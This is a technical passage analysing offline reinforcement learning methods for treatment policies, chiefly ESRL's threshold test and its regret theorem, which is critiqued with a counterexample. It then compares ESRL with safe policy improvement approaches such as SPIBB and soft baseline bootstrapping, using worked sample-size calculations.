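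These estimates can be badly misleading when the effective sample is smaller still. In *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022), the sepsis policy with the highest estimated value, 96.3, had an effective sample size of 1.27, hardly more than one record, and a bootstrap interval from 57 to 100. The paper's own method scored 87.6 on an effective sample of 528, with an interval from 85 to 90. The experiment deliberately omitted the paper's usual requirement of an effective sample of at least 200 when selecting a policy on validation data. A clinic comparing ESRL's caution with a claim of large gains should check the effective sample size before the estimated value.

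### What alpha does not promise

ESRL applies $\alpha$ separately to each state and time step. The sepsis policy has 1,000 states and ten steps, so there are 10,000 tests. Suppose the policy departs from the physicians in 400 of them at a threshold of 0.05. If the prior is correct, each departure has a probability of less than 5% of being no improvement, so the expected number of mistakes is below 20. It is much lower if most departures pass easily. For example, if that probability were 0.6% for each departure, the expected number would be 2.4.

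The clinic cannot infer from the expected number how the mistakes are distributed. The values of different states depend on the same estimates of what happens later, so one wrong estimate near the end of a stay can cause errors in many earlier decisions. An expectation of 20 could mean that the policy almost certainly contains about 20 mistakes, or that there is a 5% chance that all 400 departures are wrong.

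The clinic could keep the probability of even one mistake among 400 departures below 5% by dividing 0.05 by 400, which gives a threshold of 0.000125. For a given gain, this threshold requires about five times as many records as a threshold of 0.05. The program would also need thousands of models to estimate such a small probability by counting. The stricter threshold would probably rule out most of the departures that the 0.05 threshold allowed.

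A limit on the number of mistakes also does not limit their size. Suppose a new treatment has a 96% probability of raising the expected total reward by 0.1 and a 4% probability of lowering it by 5. Its null probability is 0.04, so it passes at 0.05, but its expected effect is a loss of about 0.1. The test measures how many models favour each treatment, not by how much. This matters less with bell-shaped posteriors, because any candidate that passes at a threshold below one half also has a positive expected gain. If some mistakes are much more harmful than others, the clinic needs to account for that when it chooses $\alpha$.

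Sonabend-W and colleagues propose a separate test for the policy as a whole. The program draws models from the posterior, follows both the learned policy and the physicians' policy in each one, and counts how often each has the higher value. The test accounts for errors that occur together and for how often patients reach each state, so a mistake in a rare state matters less than one in a common state. A clinic could require a policy to pass this test before using it. But the test relies on the same log and the same kind of prior, so it would repeat any error they caused.

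### What the reviewers questioned

The prior was one of the reviewers' main concerns. One reviewer pointed out that most of the theoretical properties assume the prior matches the distribution the true process is drawn from, and that nobody could know this in practice. In their response, published by NeurIPS, Sonabend-W and colleagues agreed that the assumption is strong but argued that the prior matters less as data accumulate. This is a good answer for common treatments, but the gate matters most for rare ones, where the prior still has a large effect.

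In the earlier example, where the usual treatment has an 80% recovery rate, a gate at 0.05 opens after 13 recoveries out of 13 if the clinic initially considers all rates equally likely. If its prior has a mean of 70% and the weight of ten patients, the gate opens only after 21 recoveries out of 21. Both priors are reasonable, and the clinic would have set the same $\alpha$ with either.

Reviewers of Sonabend-W and colleagues' paper also wanted stronger comparisons. ESRL used 250 models for Riverswim and 500 for sepsis, while the neural-network version of Q-learning used a single network. One reviewer noted that some of ESRL's advantage might come from averaging over many models. To isolate the benefit of the test, the reviewer suggested a comparison that chose actions by their mean Q-value across the same models. The same reviewer asked for comparisons with behaviour cloning and with methods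 that use an adjustable penalty to keep a policy close to the logged behaviour, since a deployer could tune the penalty much like $\alpha$. Another reviewer found Riverswim naive and the sepsis task contrived.

In response, Sonabend-W and colleagues added four methods: behaviour cloning, two kinds of network ensemble, and batch-constrained Q-learning, which considers only actions that are likely given the logged data. They reported that behaviour cloning did well on Riverswim but not on sepsis. They also reported that batch-constrained Q-learning and one of the ensembles did better on sepsis, and that ESRL did well on both. None of these methods isolates the effect of the test as directly as the mean-Q comparison would. Offline PSRL comes closer because it uses the same models and vote without the test.

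The reviewers who had asked Sonabend-W and colleagues for more experiments supported publication after reading their response. The meta-reviewer accepted the paper but told Sonabend-W and colleagues to address one reviewer's concerns about the presentation and theory, or at least to discuss those concerns as a limitation in the conclusion. That reviewer had misread the test as a count of how often the learned policy and the expert agree, partly because of an error in the notation.

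The final version, which Sonabend-W and colleagues posted on 30 October 2020, explains that separate groups of models ensure independence. However, the sentence that introduces the groups still gives both the same label, a slip the reviewers had pointed out. The conclusion does not mention the limitation. The response had promised results on two more simulated tasks, Taxi and FrozenLake, but the final version includes neither and still compares ESRL only with value iteration, Q-learning and offline PSRL. The paper's abstract refers to regret bounds "that account for any risk aversion threshold", while the abstract on its listing page makes the broader claim about sample efficiency, which also covers the quality of the behaviour policy.

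### Later gates

ESRL seems to have had little direct influence on later methods, and no well-known extension appears to use its name. The published code handles only tasks with a limited number of discrete states and actions. Sonabend-W, Laha and colleagues (2023) addressed a different problem in *Semi-Supervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning and Value Estimation for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*. Hospitals often record outcomes only in clinical notes, so obtaining the rewards a program needs takes a lot of work.

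Researchers have continued to develop gates for individual states, but these often use a count instead of a test. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) builds on SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), which came out in 2019, a year before ESRL. SPIBB treats a state-action pair as uncertain if the log contains fewer than a set number of records for it. The new policy keeps the behaviour policy's probabilities for uncertain actions and gives the remaining probability to the best of the other actions.

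A minimum count needs no prior, and a clinic can check it by looking at the log. But it doesn't account for the size of the estimated gain. With a minimum of 50 records, SPIBB would not adopt a treatment with 40 records and a very large estimated gain, but could adopt one with 60 records and a gain close to zero. ESRL might do the opposite in both cases. The two methods also have different fallbacks. If clinicians gave a rare treatment to 2% of patients in a given state, SPIBB continues to give it to 2%, whereas ESRL gives everyone in that state the most common treatment unless another passes the test.

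*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) uses a detector of unfamiliar situations to keep a medical policy near clinical practice. The paper argues that clinicians' individual decisions are safe but their sequence may not be the best one, because people struggle to take a patient's whole history into account. Its policies can therefore improve on clinicians by putting familiar actions in a better order. The variant closest to clinical practice scored 0.909 for agreement with clinicians. A policy that copied clinicians perfectly would also score very high, so agreement alone is not evidence of better outcomes.

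For doses on a continuous scale, a penalty can do part of a gate's work. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) trains its policy towards a target action that balances estimated value against distance from the logged action $a$. Where the situation counts as safe, the target $\hat a^*$ satisfies

$$\|\hat a^* - a\| \le \frac{\lambda L}{2},$$

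where $\lambda$ is the weight on estimated value and $L$ is the fastest rate at which that value can change with the action. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $L = 1$, the target can move at most 0.1 units from the logged dose. Unlike a limit on the null probability, this bound does not depend on the number of patients, so the permitted distance stays the same as evidence accumulates unless someone changes $\lambda$. It also applies only to the target used in training, and the finished policy may choose doses outside it.

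## Does the ESRL guarantee hold for every threshold and every log?

Sonabend-W and colleagues claim that ESRL's sample efficiency depends on neither the threshold nor the quality of the behaviour policy. They base this claim only on Theorem 3.4. The theorem's proof does not hold for treatments that clinicians rarely or never gave, and a counterexample with two treatments shows that the bound itself can fail.

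### The bound and its size

Suppose each episode has $\tau$ steps, there are $S$ states and $A$ actions, and the log contains $T$ episodes. Theorem 3.4 bounds the expected regret, the value lost against a benchmark policy:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)] = O\big(\tau S\sqrt{A\,T\log(SAT)}\big).$$

The $O$ notation omits a constant factor. Neither $\alpha$ nor the noise level $\epsilon$ in the clinicians' choices appears on the right-hand side, so Sonabend-W and colleagues describe the method as flexible in its risk aversion and robust to the quality of the behaviour policy.

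One reviewer of Sonabend-W and colleagues' submission objected that regret was defined over only a single episode, and suspected that a sum was missing. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than $\tau$ in one episode. The theorem's bound exceeds $\tau$ for any realistic log, so it would hold trivially under that definition. The proof in the appendix does add up the losses over all $T$ episodes, and the theorem is informative only if regret is defined as this sum. Since the program learns one policy from a finished log, the sum is $T$ times that policy's expected loss per patient. Dividing the bound by $T$ gives a bound per patient that roughly halves when the log becomes four times as long.

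Another reviewer remarked that the paper didn't discuss what the bound means in practice. The total loss over $T$ episodes cannot exceed $\tau T$, so the bound is informative only if $T$ exceeds $S^2A\log(SAT)$, even if its hidden constant is 1. For Riverswim, with six states and two actions, that requires about 640 episodes, and the logs in the main comparison had 200. For the sepsis data, with 1,000 states and 25 treatments, it requires about 760 million patients. The training set had about 10,400, so the theorem gave ESRL no protection in that experiment.

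### What the theorem assumes

The proof treats the clinic's true model as a random draw from the same prior that the program uses. The expectation therefore averages over many imaginary clinics, and the average can be good even when losses in some of them are large, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes about Bayesian regret in general. To measure how large those losses could be, Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, divide the average regret by the prior probability of the family of models that contains the true one. If the prior assigns 1% probability to clinics like the one at hand, the average regret among those clinics could be 100 times the overall average.

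The theorem also excludes thresholds that exactly equal a null probability, which is the posterior probability that the new treatment is no better than the expert's. An exact tie is very unlikely, so Sonabend-W and colleagues reasonably call the condition easy to satisfy. But a null probability close to the threshold $\alpha$ is also a problem, because an estimate from a limited number of models may fall on the wrong side of $\alpha$. A more detailed version of the proof handles this by letting the number of models grow in proportion to $T$, which requires only more computing time.

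The benchmark in Theorem 3.4 matters most to a deployer. The regret compares the learned policy with an oracle version of ESRL that has the same $\alpha$, not with the best possible policy. The oracle has access to the truly best action at each state and step, but it takes that action only if the expert's action has a probability below $\alpha$, given the log, of being the best one. Otherwise it takes the expert's action, even if that action is worse.

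A stricter threshold therefore restricts the oracle as well as the learned policy. At $\alpha = 0$, both always copy the expert, so the regret is zero even though the program has learned nothing. A regret bound that holds for every $\alpha$ gives little information about whether the deployer loses value by choosing a strict one.

### Whose visits fill the counts?

ESRL's proof follows Osband and colleagues' proof for PSRL. Before each episode, PSRL draws one model from its current posterior and computes the best policy for that model. It uses that policy during the episode, then updates the posterior with the resulting data.

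Given the history so far, the drawn model and the true model have the same distribution. The best achievable value is therefore the same in both on average, and the unknown optimum drops out of the calculation. What remains is the gap between the value of the program's policy in the drawn model and its value in reality. Osband and colleagues write this gap as a sum of one-step errors in the predicted rewards and transitions, one for each state and action along the program's path. With high probability, each error is at most of the order of

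$$\sqrt{\frac{S\log(SAT)}{\max\{1, N(s,a)\}}},$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the program has already taken action $a$ in state $s$. They also cap the error at 1 and multiply it by $\tau$, because a wrong prediction can affect the rest of the episode.

The last step is to add up the errors. Each time the program takes an action, that action's count rises by one, so its errors shrink in the pattern $1, 1/\sqrt{2}, 1/\sqrt{3}, \ldots$ The sum of the first $n$ terms is less than $2\sqrt{n}$. It is about 19 after the action has been taken 100 times and 199 after 10,000, so the average error falls from 0.19 to 0.02. The program therefore can't keep making the same mistake, because each repetition adds evidence against that action.

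In Appendix C, Sonabend-W and colleagues split ESRL's regret into two parts. One comes from gate decisions that differ from the oracle's because the number of sampled models is finite. The other comes from errors in the estimated model. They treat this second part much as Osband and colleagues do, replacing the true model with a drawn one and bounding each one-step error similarly. But Sonabend-W and colleagues use counts of records in the finished log. They get one sum of errors for the expert's actions and another for the learned actions, and bound both by citing Osband and colleagues' final summation.

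That summation works for the expert's actions in the logged states because each clinician's decision adds a term to the sum and also raises the matching count. A learned action may add a term without raising its count. If no clinician ever gave the new treatment in some state, its count there stays at zero however many patients the log contains. Each term then stays at the cap of 1, so the sum is 100 for 100 patients and 10,000 for 10,000. The total grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$, and the loss per patient need not shrink.

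The states raise a similar problem. A learned policy can lead patients into conditions that are rare in the log, where even the expert's action has few records. The proof uses the same symbols for the states in the log and the states patients would reach under the new policy, which hides the difference.

The proof also drops a factor of $\sqrt{\tau}$, a minor error compared with the problem with the counts. Osband and colleagues use $T$ for the number of time steps, whereas Theorem 3.4 uses it for the number of episodes, each $\tau$ steps long. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, restate the 2013 result for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps as $S\sqrt{AH^3K}$, leaving out logarithms, which is $\tau S\sqrt{A\tau T}$ in the notation of Theorem 3.4. Restoring the missing factor would multiply the bound by about 3.2 for the ten-step sepsis histories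 and 4.5 for Riverswim.

Goo and Hong have since proved a sharper bound for PSRL, of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ under any prior, again using the learner's own earlier visits. Apart from logarithms and a term that matters only for small $K$, it matches an earlier lower bound that no method can beat in the worst case. With the sepsis numbers, ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading term alone becomes informative after 250,000 patients. That figure assumes a program that could choose treatments for its own patients, which is a much better position than having only a log.

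### Two treatments, one of them never given

A theorem may still be true when its proof has a gap, but we can settle whether this one is by looking at a clinic with one state and one decision, where the reward is recovery. The clinic has two treatments with independent recovery rates, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 100%. The program uses exactly this prior, so it satisfies the theorem's strongest assumption. Every logged patient received treatment 1, and the log is long enough to determine its recovery rate, $x$. The program has only the prior for treatment 2.

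With $\alpha = 1$, the program follows the vote alone. Treatment 2 is better in a share $1-x$ of the models, so the program switches to it if $x$ is below one half. It switches in half of all such clinics, and the average recovery rate there is 1/2. In the other half, it keeps treatment 1, and the average rate is 3/4. The overall average is 5/8. The oracle always picks the better treatment and averages 2/3, so the regret is 1/24 per patient, or $T/24$ in total.

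For a log of 24,000 patients, this is a loss of 1,000 recoveries, while the formula in Theorem 3.4 gives about 720 if its hidden constant is 1. For 24 million patients, the loss is a million and the formula gives about 29,000. With a larger constant, the loss would still exceed the bound once the log was large enough. A better algorithm would not help, because no program can average more than 5/8 with this log. For the theorem to hold, Sonabend-W and colleagues would have to add an assumption about what the log contains.

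Under a strict threshold, the regret almost vanishes, but only because the gate restricts the oracle too. The null probability of treatment 2 is $x$, the chance that its unknown cure rate is no higher than $x$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the gate opens only in clinics where treatment 1 cures fewer than 5% of patients. The oracle's gate opens in the same clinics, so the oracle does better only where treatment 2 turns out to be even worse than treatment 1.

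*Illustration constructed for this reference; the figures come from no study.*

| α | Learned policy | Oracle with the same α | Regret per patient in Theorem 3.4 | Loss per patient against the better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.0000002 | 0.162 |
| 0.05 | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.00002 | 0.143 |
| 0.1 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.0002 | 0.122 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.646 | 0.021 | 0.042 |
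| 1 | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.042 | 0.042 |

As the threshold gets stricter, the regret in the theorem falls towards zero, while the loss relative to the better treatment nearly quadruples. At a threshold of 0.05, the policy cures 52.4% of patients on average, compared with 50% under the clinicians and 66.7% under the better treatment. A clinic that read "regret" in the usual sense, as the loss relative to the best policy, would wrongly conclude that a stricter threshold brings the policy closer to the best one.

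(Strictly speaking, the bound fails at 0.05 as well, because 0.00002 per patient still adds up in proportion to $T$. With a hidden constant of 1, it would take more than a hundred billion patients for the loss to exceed the bound.)

With more treatments, a strict threshold no longer keeps the regret small. Suppose there are 25 treatments and the log again contains only the first, which has a recovery rate of 80%. The chance that all 24 others are worse is $0.8^{24}$, or about 0.5%, so the oracle's gate opens at a threshold of 0.05. The oracle then takes the best of the 25, with an average recovery rate of about 96%. ESRL has to pick one candidate before it runs the test, and any single unlogged treatment has an 80% probability of being no better than the usual one. Its gate therefore stays shut, and the regret is 0.16 per patient. In the proof, Sonabend-W and colleagues treat the two probabilities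 as equal, which is correct for two treatments but not for this example, where they are 0.5% and 80%.

Keeping the usual treatment is still the right choice here. Each unlogged treatment is best in about 4% of models, while the usual treatment is best in only 0.5%, so an unlogged treatment wins the vote. Without the test, the program would switch from a treatment with an 80% recovery rate to one that averages 50%.

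The test also helps when the prior is wrong. In the two-treatment example, suppose the true rate of treatment 2 is always 20%, but the program still assigns equal probability to every rate. At $\alpha = 1$, it averages 47.5%, worse than the clinicians' 50%. At 0.05, it averages 50.9%. More records on treatment 1 would never correct the wrong prior for treatment 2. In both cases the strict threshold limits the harm, but for reasons unrelated to the regret bound.

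### When the claim comes close to being true

Sonabend-W and colleagues give an intuitive argument for their claim that is better than the proof. If most physicians follow a good treatment guideline, the log contains few records of other treatments, so the posteriors for those treatments stay wide and ESRL follows the guideline. If physicians disagree, the log contains many records of each treatment, the posteriors are narrow, and ESRL can find an improvement. The clinic gets a sensible policy in both cases. The argument leaves out the case in which physicians agree on a mediocre treatment, as in the example above.

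Sonabend-W and colleagues' model of the log does allow for some variety. If the noise level $\epsilon$ is above zero, every treatment keeps gaining records in every state that patients keep reaching. As the posteriors narrow, each null probability moves towards 0 or 1, except where treatments tie. Choosing a threshold of 0.01 or 0.1 then makes no difference, because a treatment that is truly better passes at both. The oracle's policy also approaches the best policy at every threshold between 0 and 1, so the benchmark no longer depends on $\alpha$. With enough varied data, the learned policy therefore approaches the best one whatever the threshold, and the influence of the prior fades, as they argue.

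How fast this happens depends on $\epsilon$, which does not appear in the bound. With two treatments, the less common one accounts for $\epsilon/2$ of the log. To collect 100 records of it, a clinic would need 1,000 patients at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and 20,000 at $\epsilon = 0.01$. In a sequence of decisions, the shares multiply. With 25 treatments and $\epsilon = 0.2$, a particular pair of departures from the standard at two given steps appears in 0.8% of 0.8% of histories, or one in about 15,600, which is more histories than the whole sepsis log contains. Sample efficiency in the ordinary sense, the number of patients needed for a given accuracy, therefore does depend on the quality of the behaviour policy.

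Later Bayesian work on fixed logs makes this dependence explicit. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied a program that samples from the posterior after training on $N$ logged records. Under a linear model of rewards and transitions, its expected loss in the first episode is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,d^3H^3}{N}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and action, and $C$ is a coverage coefficient. In a problem with a single decision, $C$ is the average, over the plausible models, of one divided by the best treatment's share of the log. If two treatments are equally likely to be best and each has half the records, $C$ is 2. If one of them has only 1% of the records, $C$ is about 50, and the clinic needs 25 times as many patients for the same bound. If one has none,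 $C$ is infinite and the bound is empty, which agrees with the counterexample.

The coverage condition need not extend to every possible policy. In *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (2026), the regret bound assumes that the log covers the states and actions visited by two policies: the truly best one and the best one under the posterior. According to the paper, its learning algorithm doesn't enforce this condition. A deployer can't check whether the log covers the best policy without knowing what that policy is.

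Theorem 3.4 assumes that the prior is correct, so it has no term for a misspecified model. By contrast, one bound in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) depends on the sum of a term that shrinks as the log grows and a misspecification term that does not. The posterior-sampling method in *On Sample-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead deliberately uses a pessimistic prior, which makes low value estimates more likely, and its guarantees depend on how diverse the data are. In the two-treatment clinic, such a prior would make the program slower to switch even without a test.

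The Riverswim experiment does not fill the gap left by the proof, because every log came from a well-trained expert with added noise, and ESRL's fallback removes most of that noise before the test. Even if half the logged moves are random, the expert's direction is the more common one in about 98.6% of logs with 20 records for a given position and step. Sonabend-W and colleagues think behaviour cloning, which did well here without any test, would probably do less well where the expert is not close to optimal.

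A harder test would use a log from a swimmer who always goes left. In the version of the task that Osband and colleagues used, each episode starts at the far left, so without noise the only reward in the log would be the small one there. The log would contain no attempts to swim right, so whether ESRL ever chose to do so would depend on the prior and on $\alpha$.

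## Guarantees of doing no worse than the existing policy

When a log covers too few alternatives to reveal the best policy, a clinic may settle for less and ask only that the new policy be no worse than the one it already has. Researchers call this *safe policy improvement*. Let $\rho(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a patient whom the staff treat under policy $\pi$ from the start of the stay. For a baseline policy $\pi_b$ and a learned policy $\pi_{\text{new}}$, the guarantee is

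$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge \rho(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The margin $\zeta$ is the loss the clinic will tolerate, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the loss exceeds it. Suppose the baseline cures 80% of patients, $\zeta$ is 0.02 and $\delta$ is 0.05. For at least 95% of the logs the clinic might have collected, the method must return a policy that cures at least 78% of patients.

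The benchmark here is the baseline at every setting of the gate, whereas ESRL's oracle changes with $\alpha$. A program that always returns the baseline meets the guarantee with a margin of zero, so the guarantee limits harm without ensuring any benefit. It also applies to the average patient, so some groups may do worse than under the baseline.

### One test for the whole policy

The most direct check is to test the finished policy once, which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed in 2015 as *high-confidence policy improvement*. A program learns a candidate policy from one part of the log and estimates its value on the remaining patients. The clinic adopts the candidate only if a lower confidence bound on its value exceeds the baseline's value. Because the program doesn't learn from the test patients, it can't choose a treatment based on two lucky recoveries and then count the same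 recoveries as evidence that the treatment works, as can happen in ESRL. With a single test, the clinic also doesn't need to work out how errors in thousands of separate tests combine.

The value estimate comes from importance sampling. If a candidate policy prescribes one treatment at each step, the estimate uses only patients who received exactly those treatments, and weights each by one divided by the probability that clinicians would have chosen that sequence. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) point out in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that importance sampling needs no model of how patients move between states, but they cite a proof that the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the number of steps.

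In a hypothetical clinic, the existing policy is known to cure 80% of patients and the candidate policy would cure 84%. The table shows roughly how many test patients it would typically take for a 95% lower bound on the candidate's cure rate to reach 80%.

| Share of clinicians who choose the candidate's treatment at each step | One decision | Ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 580 | 12,000 |
| 50% | 1,650 | 1,450,000 |

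The test set in the sepsis experiment had about 2,600 patients. That would be enough for a single decision but not for ten, even if clinicians usually agreed with the candidate policy.

A single test also accepts or rejects all the changes together. If a candidate improves treatment in 90 states and does serious harm in ten, the clinic gets either all 100 changes or none. The version Laroche and colleagues implemented partly addresses this by also testing mixtures that follow the learned policy some of the time, in steps of 10%, and the baseline otherwise. However, a mixture applies both the good and the bad changes less often.

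### Copying the baseline where records are few

SPIBB, the count-based gate that Laroche and colleagues introduced, decides separately for each pair of state and treatment. With a threshold of $N$ records, the program works as follows:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from their frequencies in the log.
2. It marks every pair with fewer than $N$ records as rare.
3. Starting from the baseline, it calculates the Q of every treatment under the current policy.
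4. In each state, it keeps the baseline's probability for every rare treatment and gives all the remaining probability to the well-sampled treatment with the highest Q.
5. It repeats the last two steps until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with a state that has four actions, here called treatments:

| Treatment | Estimated Q | Records | Baseline | SPIBB | Variant |
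|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | too few | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | enough | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | enough | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | too few | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Treatment 4 has the highest estimate, but that estimate is based on too few records, so SPIBB leaves the treatment's share at 20%. SPIBB also keeps giving treatment 1 to 10% of patients, even though that treatment looks the worst. The variant in the last column can reduce the share of a rare treatment but not increase it.

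For SPIBB itself, though not for the variant, Laroche and colleagues prove a safe-improvement guarantee. In the form given by Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) in *More for Less*, the margin is

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \rho(\pi_{\text{new}},\tilde M) + \rho(\pi_b,\tilde M).$$

$|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible magnitude of the total reward, and $\gamma$ is the per-step discount factor. $\tilde M$ is the model estimated from the log, so the last two terms subtract the improvement the program expects. The formula has no prior, and $1-\delta$ behaves like a confidence level, whereas ESRL's $\alpha$ limits a posterior probability.

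The guarantee doesn't depend on the coverage of rare pairs either. The proof divides the stay into packages, each made up of a well-sampled treatment and any rare treatments the baseline gives before the next well-sampled one. The new policy and the baseline handle rare treatments identically, so they differ only in which packages they choose. The log contains at least $N$ examples of every available package, which is enough to limit the error in its estimated result. This closes the kind of gap that undermines ESRL's theorem, where a treatment could be chosen even though its count stayed at zero, but it does so for a different benchmark.

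The argument works only if the behaviour policy and the baseline policy are the same, because otherwise the logged packages contain the wrong rare treatments. A clinic therefore can't rely on the theorem with its written protocol as the baseline if its staff often departed from that protocol.

### Eight million records for each pair

If every pair is well sampled, no baseline is needed as a fallback, and the program can simply choose the best policy in the estimated model. Wienhöft and colleagues give the number of records that this requires for each pair:

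$$N \ge \frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}.$$

Suppose a small problem has 25 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and total rewards of at most 1 in absolute value. For a margin of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the factor in front of the logarithm is 320,000 and the logarithm is about 25.6. The dataset must therefore contain about 8.2 million records of each of the 100 state-action pairs.

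SPIBB removes the need to sample every state-action pair, but its formula requires four times as many samples of the pairs where it changes the policy. For a margin of 0.1, the threshold is about 32.8 million samples per pair if the estimated improvement is ignored, and about 3.6 million if an estimated improvement of 0.2 is counted. The factor of four comes from a looser step in the proof. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a tighter version holds but have not proved it.

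Most of the logarithm comes from $2^{|S|}$, which allows for any state to follow any other. The requirement therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of states. With the sepsis data's 1,000 states and 25 treatments, and the other numbers unchanged, the rule for sampling every pair would require 226 million records of each state-treatment pair. The log has an average of five records per pair.

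### What the experiments used instead

Laroche and colleagues set $N$ between 5 and 100 in most of their experiments. In one task, which has the same dimensions as the small problem above, an agent crosses a grid of 25 cells from one corner to the opposite one and receives a reward of 1 on arrival. It moves in the intended direction 75% of the time. The discounted return is 0.4 for the baseline and 0.6 for the best policy.

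With $N = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first term of the theorem's margin is about 57, and the estimated improvement can reduce that by at most 1. The agent can't earn less than 0, so no policy can be worse than the baseline by more than 0.4. The theorem still holds, but it rules nothing out at this setting, so the evidence that low thresholds are safe has to come from the experiments.

For each log size, from 10 to 10,000 episodes, Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 logs, trained a policy on each log with every method, and calculated each policy's true value. They report the mean over all logs and the mean over the worst 1%. The second is a CVaR over logs rather than patients, so it measures how badly a clinic could do if it happened to collect a misleading log.

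Ordinary learning from the estimated model beat the baseline on average but fell well short of the best policy. Its worst 1% of policies were catastrophic, sometimes even with very large logs. This happened because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the log contained them only once or twice. SPIBB's worst 1% stayed at or above the baseline, except for a slight shortfall at low thresholds with ten-episode logs, and its average was close to the best of the methods compared. Higher thresholds made SPIBB more cautious, as intended.

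The unproven variant did better than SPIBB on both measures in this task. A baseline that is better than random tends to avoid poor actions, so an action's rarity is some evidence against it, and the variant can use this evidence. When Laroche and colleagues used logs from a random policy instead, SPIBB did slightly better. Both methods still beat their rivals with these logs, although the theorem no longer applied, and neither was completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and at most 20 episodes. Ordinary learning became safe at 100 episodes, which suggests that a varied log can provide much of the safety that a gate would.

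How much a clinic gains from SPIBB depends on the baseline it starts with. In a second set of tasks, generated at random, the baseline's value was set between that of a random policy (0%) and that of the best policy (100%). With a baseline at 10%, ordinary learning was safe and better on average, while SPIBB was too cautious on small logs. With a baseline at 90%, SPIBB and its variant were the only methods that Laroche and colleagues judged safe in the worst 1%. They counted some loss as acceptable, and described a score of −0.5 as still good. That score means losing half as much as the baseline could still have gained, so a baseline at 90% would fall to 85%.

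SPIBB can also work with a neural network when states are continuous. In a simulated helicopter task, Laroche and colleagues replaced exact counts with a sum that gives partial credit for records from nearby states. A standard deep Q-learning program learned a policy considerably worse than the baseline. SPIBB improved average performance at thresholds of 1 or more, and performance in the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or more. The theorem does not cover the partial counts or the network.

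Two of the rival methods enforce the confidence level with a safety test that returns the baseline unless the new policy passes. No new policy passed, so Laroche and colleagues reported the methods without the test. One method, which plans for the worst model consistent with the data, learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, and ignored the goal. The other subtracts a penalty from the reward for rarely tried actions. It did well on the grid with a penalty weight of 0.003, but behaved like ordinary learning at 0.002 and avoided the goal at 0.004.

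For high-confidence policy improvement, Laroche and colleagues tried values of $\delta$ from 0.1 to 1. Average performance was highest at 1, where the method has no confidence requirement, but the policies were very unsafe on small logs. They kept 0.9, a nominal confidence of 10%, as the best compromise. Their lower bound subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the estimated value. At $\delta = 0.05$, the multiple is about 1.64 for a large test set. At 0.9 it is about −1.28, so the "lower bound" lies above the estimate, and if two candidates have equal estimates, the one with less evidence scores higher.

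The tuning therefore gave up the guarantee to improve performance, as did setting the SPIBB threshold to 5 or 100. Laroche and colleagues could make this choice because they could check each policy's true value in a simulator. A clinic that uses the same setting on its own log is not protected by the theorem and cannot repeat the check.

### Ways to need fewer records

**Soft constraints.** Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace SPIBB's all-or-nothing cut-off with a budget $\epsilon$ for each state $s$:

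$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) - \pi_b(a\mid s)\big| \le \epsilon.$$

The error $e(s,a)$ shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records, so moving patients to a well-sampled treatment uses less of the budget. If the new policy is also at least as good as the baseline in every state, according to the baseline's estimated Q values, then with probability $1-\delta$ its true value is at most $\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ below the baseline's. This bound holds for every starting state, so it also limits losses for groups of patients that an overall average could hide.

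In the problem with 25 states, a margin of 0.1 gives a budget of 0.005. Suppose the usual treatment has 400 records in some state and an alternative has 100. The program may then move about 0.8% of patients to the alternative, or 0.2% if the alternative has only four records. Moving all patients would require about 2.7 million records of each treatment. The guarantee is therefore meaningful even for a small log, but the permitted change is too small to have a noticeable effect on the clinic.

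The theorem covers only one round of improvement, but the full method uses repeated rounds. To cover these, Nadjahi and colleagues also assume that the average error in the states that follow a treatment is not much larger than the error for the treatment itself. With a discount factor of 0.95, it must be less than about 1.05 times as large. If 400 patients receive a treatment and then split evenly among four new conditions, each condition has 100 records and the error doubles, unless other patients add records. Wienhöft and colleagues note that the assumption rarely holds. Nadjahi and colleagues still report better average results and safer policies than with SPIBB in their experiments.

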